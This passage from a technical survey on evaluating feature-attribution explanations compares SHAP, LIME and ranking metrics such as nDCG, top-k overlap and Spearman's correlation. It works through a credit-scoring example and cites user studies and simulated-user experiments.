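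LIME's lists were the most repetitive. They used only 34 of the 111 available features, and one feature appeared in about 90 per cent of them. Analysts rated LIME lower than the other two for helping them decide quickly, and they did take longer with it. Jesus and colleagues suspect that the repetition made LIME less popular. A feature that comes up in almost every case may be important to the model, and nDCG would give the list full credit for it each time, but an analyst who has seen it 50 times learns little from seeing it again.

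Jesus and colleagues didn't vary the order of the features. They also didn't score the explanations against a reference ranking, so their study can't show whether a better score would have led to better decisions.

### Whether metric scores predict usefulness

Colin, Fel and colleagues, in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, asked directly whether a standard metric predicts how useful an explanation is. Their experiments had 1,150 participants and used heat maps of images from six explainers. There were three tasks, each with a different image classifier:

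- In the first, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background. Half of the pictures were ones it had got wrong, so people couldn't do well just by recognizing the animal.
- In the second, it distinguished two families of leaves that most people can't tell apart.
- In the third, it often confused two species of fox.

In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers and heat maps, then predicted its answers for seven new images without heat maps. Other participants studied the images without heat maps, or with heat maps unrelated to the classifier. Each person used only one kind of explanation, and each group had about 30 people.

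The researchers calculated each group's usefulness score by dividing its accuracy by that of the group without heat maps. A score of 1.20 means that a group predicted the classifier's output 20 per cent more accurately than the group without heat maps.

| Heat map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
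| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The best explainer depended on the task. Grad-CAM was the most useful for huskies and wolves, but the plain gradient and SmoothGrad were slightly better for leaves. None of them helped with foxes.

Colin and colleagues then compared the usefulness of explanations with their scores on the deletion test. Explanations with higher scores weren't more useful and, if anything, were slightly less so. On the two tasks where heat maps helped, the least useful explanation methods were among the best on the deletion test.

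This should worry anyone who chooses explainers by their deletion scores, but the evidence is limited. Each task had only six explainers, and with six points a correlation has to be above about 0.8 to be statistically significant, so a moderate positive relationship could have gone unnoticed.

The result is also weak evidence about top-weighted measures, because a deletion test on a large image gives hardly any extra weight to the top of the ranking, and people looking at a heat map don't see a ranked list. On a list of eight features, nDCG or top-k overlap may or may not predict usefulness better.

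The fox task suggests another reason a good ranking can fail to help. Heat maps show which regions of an image influenced the classifier, but not what about those regions mattered. Both species have ears, so a user who learns that the ears mattered still doesn't know which ear shape belongs to which fox. Across the three tasks, explanations helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. A feature list has a similar gap if it shows that income mattered but not whether a higher income would have raised the score.

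### What a direct test would need

To show that a better top-weighted score leaves readers better informed, researchers would need to give people lists with different scores and test what they learn about the *model*. The two explainers in the credit example would be a useful pair, because A has the higher nDCG and B has the higher rank correlations. If people learned more from A's list, that would favour nDCG over the correlations, though A's smaller errors in points could also explain the result.

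The choice of questions could decide the result, as the choice of feature pairs can with pairwise rank agreement. If the test asked which of two features took off more points, someone who believed B's list completely would get 23 of the 28 pairs right, and someone who believed A's would get 18. If it asked only about the three main features, the person who believed A's list would do better. A fairer test would take its questions from a real task, such as advising an applicant on what to change, or ask people to predict the model's scores for new applicants, as Colin and colleagues did with images.

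A second experiment could measure the position discount. The researchers would build a model whose features are worth evenly spaced numbers of points, such as 24, 21, 18 and so on down to 3. For each participant, they would randomly choose one neighbouring pair in the correct list and swap the two features, together with the two scores. Every swap would be the same size in points, so the researchers could compare how much it harmed people's predictions at each place in the list.

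Existing measures differ widely in how heavily they penalize swapping the first two features relative to swapping the last two. The next table shows this ratio for each measure, with points as gains.

| Position weight | Cost of the top swap relative to the bottom swap |
|---|---|
| Linear, as in the deletion test | 1 |
| Geometric, $p = 0.9$ | 1.9 |
| Geometric, $p = 0.75$ | 5.6 |
| $1/\log_2(\text{rank}+1)$ | 21 |
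| Geometric, $p = 0.5$ | 64 |

Even a fairly small experiment might distinguish a ratio of 2 from one of 20. Researchers could also edit the lists by hand to get as many different scores as they wanted, so they wouldn't have to rely on six explainers.

None of the experiments described here tests whether people do better with rankings that score higher on a rank-based metric. Colin and colleagues come closest to linking metric scores with understanding, but they used heat maps and a test that barely favours the top features. Munduku and Negre isolated the effect of order but had no model's ranking to compare it with. Alt and colleagues had a metric based on when people stop reading, but they tested only one ranking method against a fixed set of sentences, so they couldn't compare higher-scoring rankings with lower-scoring ones.

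## Why important features end up low in the list

People who read only the first few features miss little if the important ones are all at the top. But an explainer can rank an important feature low even when its attributions are exact, so reducing sampling noise won't always prevent this.

### Shared credit

Features that carry the same information split the credit for it. Suppose the lender records income three times, as annual income, monthly salary and average bank deposits, and the three figures are almost perfectly correlated. A model trained on all three might give each a third of the weight, so income's 12 points become three contributions of 4 points. Each of the three then ties with account age for fifth place, below years employed and loan size. Income still takes 12 points off the applicant's score, but a notice with four reasons would no longer mention it.

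This can happen even if the model uses only annual income. Versions of SHAP differ in how they fill in features they haven't revealed yet. Some ignore the revealed features, which gives annual income all 12 points and its two copies none. Others estimate hidden features from the revealed ones, so whichever of the three features comes first determines the other two and gets all 12 points. Each comes first in a third of the orders, so each gets 4 points on average, including the two that the model never uses.

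Giles and colleagues constructed an extreme case by generating 10,000 rows of data with five features, each of which contained all the useful information. They repeated the analysis 25 times. SHAP gave the five features nearly equal importance, and random variation between runs determined their order.

They also compared the scores with cosine similarity, which ignores rank. If three nearly identical features score 4.1, 4.0 and 3.9 in one run and 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1 in the next, their order reverses but the cosine similarity is 0.999.

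Adding up the attributions of the three income features puts income back in third place with 12 points, though someone has to decide which features belong together. The sum also has to keep the signs. If a model subtracts 20 points for annual income and adds 8 for monthly salary, the net effect is still a loss of 12, but adding the absolute values would give 28 and put income above debt ratio.

Openja, Laberge and Khomh (2023), in *Detection and Evaluation of bias-inducing Features in Machine learning*, removed highly correlated features before training because such features can distort a ranking. This makes the list easier to interpret, but it then describes a different model.

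### Influence spread over many features

The top features can be in the right order and still account for only a small part of the prediction. The share of the total attribution held by the top $k$ of $n$ features is

$$s_k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} |\phi_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\phi_i|},$$

with the features sorted by absolute value. In the credit example the top three hold 77 per cent.

Suppose a text model scores a review of 200 words. Ten words contribute 2 points each and the other 190 contribute half a point each. The top ten words contribute 20 of the 115 points, or 17 per cent. Reaching 80 per cent takes 154 words, compared with four features in the credit example. Each of the 190 words matters little, but together they have almost five times the influence of the top ten.

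Whether the remaining 190 features affect the result depends on their signs. They could easily decide the prediction if they all push in the same direction, but they cancel out if half push each way. The formula gives 17 per cent in both cases, so it helps to report the signed total of these features too, as SHAP's waterfall plot does.

The next table shows the share of total attribution that the top ten features account for in lists of different lengths, for three ways attributions might shrink with rank.

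| Features in the list | All equal | Proportional to one over rank | Each 20% smaller than the one above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 81% | 90% |
| 60 | 17% | 63% | 89% |
| 200 | 5% | 50% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 39% | 89% |

Showing only ten features therefore omits little of the explanation for some models and most of it for others. There doesn't seem to be a published survey of which pattern is more common, but anyone with a full set of SHAP values can calculate the top ten features' share of the total attribution. This calculation isn't useful for LIME's default lists, which contain only ten features, so the share is always 100 per cent.

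When many features matter, their scores also tend to be close together. In another of Giles and colleagues' datasets, all 15 features were informative. One was clearly the most important, and the others fell into a medium and a low group. Scores varied enough between runs that many features were likely to swap ranks, so someone reading the top five would probably see a partly random selection from the medium group.

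### What the explainer counts as important

An explainer's definition of "important" can also differ from the reader's. In work on logical explanations, a feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction, and irrelevant otherwise. Yu and colleagues counted these minimal sets. In the credit example, when the lender rejected anyone at least 76 points below average, all eight features were relevant, even postcode.

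Shapley values don't follow this distinction. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, give an example with two yes/no features that works like this bank's rule for credit limits:

| | Low income | High income |
|---|---|---|
| Student card | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Standard card | $500 | $2,500 |

A customer has a student card and a high income. The card alone guarantees the $2,000 limit, so card type is relevant and income is irrelevant. If the four combinations of card type and income are equally common, the average limit is $1,750, and the SHAP values must add up to the $250 difference between this customer's limit and the average.

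| Order of revealing | Card type | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Card type, then income | +$250 | $0 |
| Income, then card type | −$250 | +$500 |
| Average (Shapley value) | $0 | +$250 |

SHAP ranks income first and assigns card type a value of zero, although no change in income would have altered this customer's limit. Income ranks first because a high income raises the expected limit as long as the card type is unknown.

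Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, found the same problem in classifiers. One of them has four features that can each be 0 or 1. In the case they explain, the features are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the answer is yes. The classifier answers no when feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three features differs from its value in this case, and yes otherwise. Features 2, 3 and 4 therefore guarantee a yes, whatever feature 1 is. No other minimal set of features guarantees a yes, so feature 1 is irrelevant.

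But revealing that feature 1 is 0 makes a yes less likely while any of the others is unknown. The probability falls by 3/16 if none of the other three is known, by 1/4 if one or two are known, and not at all if all three are known. Feature 1 is equally likely to come first, second, third or fourth, so its Shapley value is

$$-\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{3}{16}+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{4}+0\right) \approx -0.172.$$

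The three relevant features get 0.120 each. Sorted by absolute value, the irrelevant feature comes first.

Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 possible functions of four yes/no features. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in at least one case for 61.7 per cent of the functions, but only in about 10 per cent of individual cases. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such functions exist for any number of features, and Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, make the same argument with a small decision tree.

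The problem also occurred in decision trees trained on six small benchmark datasets. The table shows the percentage of cases affected. "Top" and "bottom" mean the first two and last two places in the list for datasets with six features, and the first three and last three for the others.

| Dataset | Features | Irrelevant feature above a relevant one | Relevant feature at the bottom, below an irrelevant one | Irrelevant feature at the top, above a relevant one |
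|---|---|---|---|---|
| corral | 6 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| mux6 | 6 | 59.4 | 59.4 | 0.0 |
| 3of9 | 9 | 56.6 | 36.7 | 30.9 |
| xd6 | 9 | 56.3 | 56.3 | 45.7 |
| mof3710 | 10 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| par5+5 | 10 | 32.3 | 32.3 | 0.0 |

On three of the six datasets, no irrelevant feature reached the top places in this way, but on two of those three, relevant features often ended up at the bottom.

These figures come from exact Shapley values, so sampling noise can't explain them. (The SHAP software reproduced the exact order in only 3.5 per cent of cases on these models.) The calculation also assumes that every combination of feature values is equally likely, which is rarely true of real data, so the rates for real lenders or hospitals could be quite different.

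A defender of SHAP could reply that Shapley values measure something different, namely how much learning a feature's value changes the expected prediction. An employee who had to guess the customer's limit from one fact would learn more from the high income, which moves the estimate by $500, than from the card type, which moves it by $250. But a customer who wants to know whether a pay cut would lower the limit needs the logical answer, which is that it wouldn't.

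Huang and Marques-Silva respond to the general idea by quoting earlier work on Shapley values, which stated that a feature with no influence on the prediction would get a value of zero. Income has no influence on this customer's limit, but it affects the limits of customers with standard cards. Whether the statement holds for SHAP therefore depends on whether "influence" refers to one case or to the whole model.

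In their later paper, Létoffé and colleagues argue that the Shapley value is sound but that SHAP applies it to the wrong function. They propose replacing the expected prediction with a function that equals 1 if the revealed features guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. With this function, a feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. In the card example, card type gets 1 and income gets 0. In the four-feature classifier, the relevant features get a third each and feature 1 gets 0.

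The new function can also rank features differently from counting minimal sets. For the lender with the 76-point cutoff, it gives missed payments and debt ratio 0.42 each, income 0.05 and years employed 0.04. Income stays third, whereas Yu and colleagues' method put it last.

But these scores are no longer in points or dollars, so an applicant can't use them to see how much their income lowered the result. They are also harder to compute. For some kinds of model, exact SHAP values are quick to calculate but computing the new scores is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that works in every case.

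Létoffé and colleagues therefore also tried a simpler change, in which SHAP explains whether the outcome would be the same as in the current case. They tested it on six small trees from earlier work on the problem. Standard SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 of the 112 possible cases, and the modified version did so in none. The change wouldn't help with the four-feature classifier, because the current outcome there is yes and SHAP was already explaining whether the outcome would be yes.

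### Small effects with large consequences

Sometimes a feature ranks low because its effect on the score really is small, but it still has serious consequences. Postcode takes only 2 points off the applicant's score. Suppose it does the same to 20,000 applicants from one area, and about 1 per cent of them score within each one-point band near the cutoff. The lender would reject about 400 people because of where they live, and postcode could rank last in each of their explanations.

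A feature can also act through other features. If living in that area makes it harder to find well-paid work, the 12 points for income are partly due to postcode. An attribution ranking based only on each feature's direct contribution would leave out this indirect effect.

Openja and colleagues tried to measure both direct and indirect influence. They swapped a feature's values, for example by changing men to women in the data, and used four distance measures to quantify how far the distribution of predictions moved. To capture indirect influence, they also swapped the features that the first one might affect, one at a time, and added up the results. They called features that moved the predictions a lot "bias-inducing" and compared the ranking of features by this influence with the ranking by average SHAP value.

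One of the paper's models predicted reoffending from five features in the COMPAS data on criminal defendants. Under three of the four distance measures, race was more bias-inducing than sex but less important according to SHAP. This is weak evidence, because race and sex only swapped fourth and fifth place. The paper's description of the combined effects also contradicts this result by putting sex ahead of race.

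The contrast was larger in a model that predicted the final grades of Portuguese secondary-school students from 23 features. Sex ranked second or third for bias but 21st by SHAP. Openja and colleagues report an agreement of 0.86 to 0.87 between the two rankings, but their formula leaves out the factor of 6 in Spearman's correlation. Including it lowers the agreement to about 0.15 to 0.24.

However, some of this disagreement may come from the method. The researchers had to assume an order in which features affect one another, and each feature's bias score adds up its pairings with the features after it. Sex came first and had 22 such pairings, while the student's guardian came second to last, had only one, and ranked last for bias. A large score also shows only that swapping the feature changes the predictions, which does not prove that the model is unfair.

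Developers can also deliberately build models that make a sensitive feature look unimportant in explanations. A reviewer checking for discrimination should therefore look up the sensitive features by name, wherever they rank, and test their effect on decisions separately.

### Averaging over many cases

A feature that decides a few cases can disappear when an explainer summarizes many. The average absolute attribution, which SHAP uses to rank features for a whole dataset, is

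$$\Phi_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} |\phi_i(x_j)|,$$

where $N$ is the number of cases and $\phi_i(x_j)$ is the attribution of feature $i$ in case $j$.

Suppose the credit model also subtracts 60 points for a past bankruptcy, which 10 of 1,000 applicants have. The average applicant loses 0.6 points, so SHAP attributes −59.4 points to bankruptcy for those ten and +0.6 points for everyone else. In a linear model, a yes/no feature with weight $w$ that applies to a share $p$ of cases has an average absolute attribution of $2|w|p(1-p)$. For bankruptcy, this is 1.2 points. If postcode adds or subtracts 2 points for every applicant, its average is 2, so it ranks above bankruptcy.

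Bankruptcy lowers each of the ten applicants' scores by more than the 40 points that missed payments took off in the main example, so it may well come first in their individual explanations. But someone who reads only the summary for the whole dataset could conclude that the model hardly uses bankruptcy.

The result depends on how the summary combines the cases:

| Summary | Bankruptcy | Postcode |
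|---|---|---|
| Average absolute attribution | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Root mean square | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Largest absolute attribution | 59.4 | 2.0 |

Ranking features by the root mean square of their attributions gives more weight to rare large effects, because it squares the attributions before averaging them. Ranking by the largest attribution ignores how often a feature matters. This is useful for finding rare but decisive features, but one faulty record could put a feature at the top.

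SHAP's beeswarm plot would show the ten bankruptcies as a cluster of dots far from the rest. But by default, the plot displays only the features with the highest average absolute attribution, so it could leave out bankruptcy in a model with dozens of features.

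## How scores respond to an important feature in a low place

A measure's score should change when an explainer ranks an important feature too low. The next table uses the credit example to show how much the usual measures change. It starts from the reference ranking and moves debt ratio, which accounts for 25 of the 100 lost points, down one place at a time. Each feature it passes moves up one place. When debt ratio reaches seventh place, the ranking is the same as explainer B's.

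| Place of debt ratio | Top-3 overlap | nDCG | nDCG@3 | RBO, $p = 0.9$ | Spearman's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.976 | 0.972 | 0.955 | 0.976 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.959 | 0.835 | 0.928 | 0.929 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.947 | 0.835 | 0.910 | 0.857 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.938 | 0.835 | 0.897 | 0.762 |
| 7 | 0.67 | 0.931 | 0.835 | 0.887 | 0.643 |
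| 8 | 0.67 | 0.925 | 0.835 | 0.879 | 0.500 |
| *Average random order* | 0.38 | 0.700 | 0.431 | 0.712 | 0.000 |
| *Exact reverse order* | 0.00 | 0.521 | 0.095 | 0.589 | −1.000 |

Top-3 overlap falls only when debt ratio drops to fourth place, and the score is the same whether debt ratio ranks fourth or last. nDCG@3 also changes when debt ratio moves from second to third, but it too stays the same for any rank below third.

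The other three measures fall at every step. For nDCG, the first step lowers the score by 0.024 and the last by only 0.006, because the discount hardly changes near the bottom of the list. Spearman's correlation squares the distance a feature has moved, so the last step lowers it six times as much as the first. It is hard to think of a reader who would be harmed six times as much by a drop from seventh to last as by a drop from second to third.

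### Why 0.93 flatters

A list that puts the second most important of these eight features second to last still has an nDCG of 0.931. That score looks high partly because the scale doesn't start at zero. A random order of the features scores 0.70 on average, and the exact reverse scores 0.52.

Missed payments also contribute 40 of the 70.6 discounted points in the ideal sum, so any list that starts with them scores at least 0.87. An explainer that put missed payments first and ranked the other seven features at random would average 0.925, barely below B's score.

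The discount is also mild. Debt ratio keeps a third of its value in seventh place, so B loses 7.4 discounted points on it and regains 2.6 because five other features each move up a place.

How good a score is therefore depends on the gains, the cutoff and the length of the list. A score of 0.9 would be unimpressive on the full credit list. But Murata and colleagues reasonably read an nDCG@3 of about 0.9 as strong agreement on the top three artistic styles, because a random order would average only 0.18 with their exponential gains and 16 styles.

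Long lists can inflate nDCG even more. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2013) proved in *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* that, with the logarithmic discount, nDCG approaches 1 for every ranking method as the list grows, even a random one. It does so slowly. If 30 per cent of features count as important and each gain is either 0 or 1, a random order averages 0.64 with 10 features, 0.69 with 100 and 0.78 with 1,000. The proof assumes that the share of important features stays the same, so it doesn't cover cases like the disk failures described earlier, where only a few of many measurements mattered.

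The same paper proved that, on large datasets, the better of two substantially different ranking methods still reliably gets the higher nDCG, even though both scores approach 1. nDCG can therefore be sound for comparing two explainers even though it is a poor way to grade a single one.

### Correcting for chance

The random average needs no simulation. In a random order, every feature is equally likely to be in every place, so the expected gain at each place is the mean gain, $\bar g$. Multiplying this by the sum of the discounts gives the expected DCG, and dividing by the ideal DCG gives the expected nDCG:

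$$\text{nDCG}_{\text{rand}} = \frac{\bar g \sum_{r=1}^{n} 1/\log_2(r+1)}{\text{ideal DCG}} = \frac{12.5 \times 3.953}{70.6} = 0.70.$$

De Brouwer, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AssayBench*, use this average to rescale nDCG. Their benchmark asks models to rank the genes most likely to affect the outcome of a laboratory experiment, and some experiments are much easier to score well on than others. Their adjusted nDCG is

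$$\frac{\text{nDCG} - \text{nDCG}_{\text{rand}}}{1 - \text{nDCG}_{\text{rand}}},$$

which is 1 for the ideal order and 0 for an average random one. Explainer A scores 0.96 and B scores 0.77, so the gap between them grows from 0.06 to 0.19. (The idea is older. *Compound virtual screening by learning-to-rank with gradient boosting decision tree* (2022) used the same formula for ranking chemical compounds.)

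The exact reverse order would score −0.60, but De Brouwer and colleagues set negative scores to 0. Keeping the negative scores would be better for explanations, because a reversed list misleads people more than a shuffled one.

Even 0.77 overstates B's quality, because B still earns most of that score by putting missed payments first. An evaluator who expects any reasonable explainer to get the first feature right could use 0.925 as the baseline instead of 0.70, which would give A a score of 0.84 and B a score of 0.08.

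For a single prediction, rescaling never changes which explainer is ahead, because it subtracts the same number from both scores and then divides both by the same number. It can change the winner when an evaluator averages over many predictions. *Joint Upper & Lower Bound Normalization for IR Evaluation* (Karmaker and Feng, 2022) tested this on eight methods for ranking search results. For many of the 10,000 queries, a random order would have scored between 0.5 and 0.6. On the 1,000 queries where the methods beat chance by the least, nDCG and the adjusted version disagreed in 46 of 140 comparisons about whether two methods differed significantly. They never disagreed over the full set of queries, or on the 1,000 where the methods beat chance by the most.

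The correction also has a drawback. The applicant mentioned earlier lost 14 points to one feature, 13 to each of two others and 12 to each of the remaining five. The order of these features hardly matters, and nDCG is high even for poor orders. It averages 0.977 for random orders and is 0.964 for the exact reverse. But the adjusted score stretches the gap between 0.977 and 1 over the whole scale. Swapping the first two features, which are one point apart, lowers nDCG by 0.007 and the adjusted score by 0.32. An average over applicants could therefore depend mostly on those whose feature order matters least. Adding up the DCG of all the applicants before rescaling would avoid this.

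### Misplaced, or correctly low

A feature can rank low because the explainer is wrong or because the feature has little effect on the score. B wrongly ranks debt ratio seventh, although it takes off 25 points. The reference ranking correctly puts postcode eighth, because it takes off 2 points. A list that matches the reference ranking gets a perfect score on every measure in the table, but a reader who stops after four lines learns nothing about postcode, whose small effect can still get hundreds of people rejected.

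In a model without interactions, removing a single feature, as in the deletion test, can distinguish the two cases. Removing debt ratio restores 25 points, far more than expected from B's list, while removing postcode restores 2. A better explainer would rank debt ratio higher than B does but leave postcode where it is.

Putting the consequences into the gains can make the measure score a false account of the model above a true one. Suppose an evaluator gives postcode a gain of 40, as high as missed payments. The reference ranking then scores only 0.913, while explainer A, which wrongly puts postcode fourth, scores 0.952. It seems better to score accuracy with one measure and check separately whether readers find the features they need.

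Sometimes the important finding is that a feature ranks low. Heuss, de Rijke and Anand (2024), in *RankingSHAP*, built a toy hiring model that ranks candidates by skills, experience and grades. The model cuts a candidate's score to a tenth if they don't meet the job requirements, unless they graduated from one favoured university. The paper then explains what determined the order of candidates in several groups.

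In one group everyone met the requirements, so meeting them made no difference to the order, and the feature's correct attribution was close to zero. In another group, one graduate of the favoured university didn't meet them. The feature again got a low score, because the model had not applied a requirement it usually applies. Both low scores were correct, but only the second was a sign of bias. Comparing each explanation with those for other groups, and checking how much the university had mattered, distinguished the two cases.

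### Scores at several depths

A single score can make a ranking look better than it is, and the simplest remedy is to report several. Top-k overlap at every depth shows that B's list is incomplete from the second place to the sixth and complete at the seventh, so one feature is ranked five places too low. With several scores, however, there may be no overall winner, as with A and B earlier, and anyone who wants a particular result can pick a depth that gives it. Choosing the depth before seeing the scores prevents this.

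An evaluator can also report coverage, the top features' share of the total attribution, but coverage can hide a mistake when it is calculated from the explainer's own numbers. Suppose B gives debt ratio 2.5 points and gets every other feature right. Its attributions add up to 77.5 points, and the first three features account for 60 of them, or 77 per cent. The correct list also has a coverage of 77 per cent, so coverage doesn't reveal the mistake. Unlike LIME, SHAP requires attributions to add up to the prediction, and checking this would reveal the mistake because B's total is 22.5 points too low.

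Heuss and colleagues measured errors in order and errors in size separately, each at three depths. Their order error is the average number of places by which features are off, and their value error is the average difference between the attributions and the reference values. At a depth of three, they average over the *reference ranking's* top three features, wherever the explainer ranked them. The order error therefore reflects how far an important feature has dropped, which top-3 overlap does not. As debt ratio moves from second place to eighth, the top-3 order error rises at every step, from 0 through 0.67, 1, 1.33, 1.67 and 2 to 2.33.

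They tested this on a model that ranks search results using 46 features. The table shows four of the explainers, including one that averages ordinary SHAP values over the top five results and RankLIME, a version of LIME for ranked lists.

| Explainer | Order error, top 3 | Order error, top 10 | Order error, all | Value error, top 3 | Value error, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 21.1 | 18.6 | 15.3 | 0.0288 | 0.0029 |
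| SHAP, averaged | 2.7 | 5.8 | 8.4 | 0.0213 | 0.0060 |
| RankLIME, averaged | 1.2 | 6.2 | 9.1 | 0.0281 | 0.0026 |
| RankingSHAP | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.8 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

RankLIME placed the top three features more accurately than averaged SHAP, but SHAP did better over the top ten and over the whole list. RankLIME put the top three within about one place of where they belonged, while the importance values it gave them were almost as far off as random numbers, an error that a measure of order alone would not detect.

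RankingSHAP's lead is less informative because the reference values came from estimating the same quantity RankingSHAP estimates, with many samples. Heuss and colleagues warn that exact values may be impossible to obtain.

Value errors are meaningful only if both sets of numbers have the same units. Averaged SHAP did worse than random numbers over all 46 features, probably in part because it explains the scores of individual search results rather than their order. Value errors are therefore best for checking an explainer against a reference of the same kind, such as a fast SHAP run against a slow one.

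### Measures on chosen features

A reader who looks for particular features needs a metric computed on those features. Krishna and colleagues intended pairwise rank agreement and Spearman's correlation for this purpose. But in their experiments on tables and text, they computed both over every feature, so there is still little evidence of how these metrics behave on the sets that real users pick.

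If a loan officer chooses to compare debt ratio and income, pairwise rank agreement falls to 0 when debt ratio moves to third place and stays at 0 if it drops further. If the officer compares debt ratio and postcode, agreement stays at 1 until debt ratio drops to last place. The officer has to guess which comparison will reveal a problem. The measure also needs at least two features, so the officer can't use it to check postcode alone.

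An evaluator can list critical features, such as postcode, in advance and record the share that appears in the first $k$ places, which is a form of recall. With postcode as the only critical feature and a limit of four, the reference ranking and B score 0, while A scores 1 because it wrongly places postcode in the first four. An explainer that put postcode first for every applicant would always score 1. Recall tests what readers will see, so it has to be paired with a test of accuracy. A low result for an accurate explainer is a reason to change the display, for example by always showing postcode on its own line. The list of critical features can also be incomplete, and recall would not detect a proxy for race that nobody had thought to list.

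Software can group correlated features more easily than people can spot them. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which data scientists explored explanations of a model with redundant features. Only 3 of the 11 participants mentioned the redundancy. When a lender has recorded income three times, scoring those three features as a group deals with the problem.

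But grouping can also hide a mistake. Debt ratio depends on income, so an evaluator could reasonably put the two in one group, worth 37 points. If B gives debt ratio 2.5 points and income 12, the group gets 14.5 and still comes second, so B's list is in perfect order. Reporting scores both with and without groups would reveal the mistake.

### A discount fitted to readers

The most direct way to fix a top-weighted measure would be to replace its assumed discount with one based on readers' attention, measured in experiments like those described earlier. But the evaluator would need new measurements for each display and task, and would still be averaging over people who read very differently.

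Changing the discount also changes the score a random order would get, which makes raw scores misleading. The next table uses points as gains.

| Discount | B's nDCG | Random average | B's adjusted nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, $p = 0.5$ | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| $1/\log_2(\text{rank}+1)$ | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Geometric, $p = 0.95$ | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.56 |

B's raw score is highest for the most patient reader, but its score after the correction for chance is lowest for that reader. A patient reader gets most of the points in any order, so a good order can add less, and B achieves a smaller share of that gain. An evaluator who fits a discount to real readers should therefore also recalculate the random average.

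### Simulated users

All the measures so far score the list itself, but we can also score what someone could do with it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two such tests. In forward simulation, the user predicts the model's output from an input and an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, the user sees an input, its output and an explanation, and predicts the output for a changed input.

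Because studies with people are slow and expensive, Chen, Johnson and colleagues replaced the people with a second machine-learning model. They trained it to predict the right answers to the participants' task from what participants would see, including the explanation. Its accuracy on new examples shows whether the explanation contains the information needed for the task.

They compared these simulated users with online workers, 20 for each kind of explanation. One task was to judge whether raising a particular feature would raise the model's output. Another was to judge whether the model's training data contained a planted error, in which the average age had replaced the real ages of some high earners.

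| Task | Information shown | Simulated user | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of raising a feature | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Planted error in the data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Model's predictions only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

LIME was far better for the first task and SHAP for the second, for both the simulated users and the people. A single score for each explainer could not have predicted both results. But the simulated users were much more accurate than the people, and some small differences didn't carry over to people. On the first task, SHAP gave the simulated user a slight advantage over no explanation, while people did slightly worse with it than with no explanation. Chen, Johnson and colleagues recommend the method for choosing which explanations to test on people, not for replacing those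 tests.

The simulated user processes every number it receives, so it never misses a feature in a low place, such as the one on the seventh line. The method can therefore detect that B gave debt ratio too small a score, but not that a correct score is on a line that users don't read. An evaluator could model attention by hiding every line below the fourth, or by hiding lines at random with probabilities taken from a fitted discount. The drop in accuracy would then measure how much the task depends on the hidden lines.

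Language models can also stand in for users without special training. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked four of them to predict the output of text classifiers. Three predicted slightly better with explanations than without, and the fourth predicted worse. The language models seemed to rely mainly on prior knowledge. On several datasets, they matched the classifier more than 70 per cent of the time when given only a description of the task and the names of the classes. The classifier had got half of the test cases wrong, so always giving the right answer would have matched it only 50 per cent of the time.

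In one comparison, the classifier chose between dentists, physicians and surgeons. One method explained "dentist" with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth". Another explained it with words about professors and scholarship, which counted against that label. Both methods had the same average score, 0.712.

Hiding the class names forces the language model to use the explanations, but it creates another shortcut. An "explanation" that only revealed the name of each hidden class beat every real method. Poché and colleagues recommend including this kind of empty explanation as a baseline, testing more cases that the classifier gets wrong, and using several language models.

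Credit scoring would be especially prone to the first problem. Any language model associates missed payments and heavy debts with rejection, so it could probably predict most rejections from the application form alone. Moving debt ratio from second to seventh in the feature list might not change any of its predictions. Repeating the test with the features in random order would show whether the language model was using the order at all.

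### Which measure for which reader

*EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), a guide to designing explanations for people without technical training, points out that users' needs differ even when the task is the same. A house seller may want to know how to raise a predicted price, while an estate agent wants to know why the prediction differs from their own. Explanations of the credit model have at least three kinds of reader, who need different measures.

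| Reader | Question | Main measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applicant | Why was I rejected? | True points covered by the four reasons given | 79 | 66 |
| Model developer | Which parts of this list can I trust? | Average places off, top three features | 0 | 2 |
| | | Average places off, all eight features | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Bias auditor | How much does postcode matter? | Error in postcode's attribution | 6 points | 0 points |

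(The last row assumes that A gives postcode 8 points to match its fourth place, and that B gives it the correct 2.)

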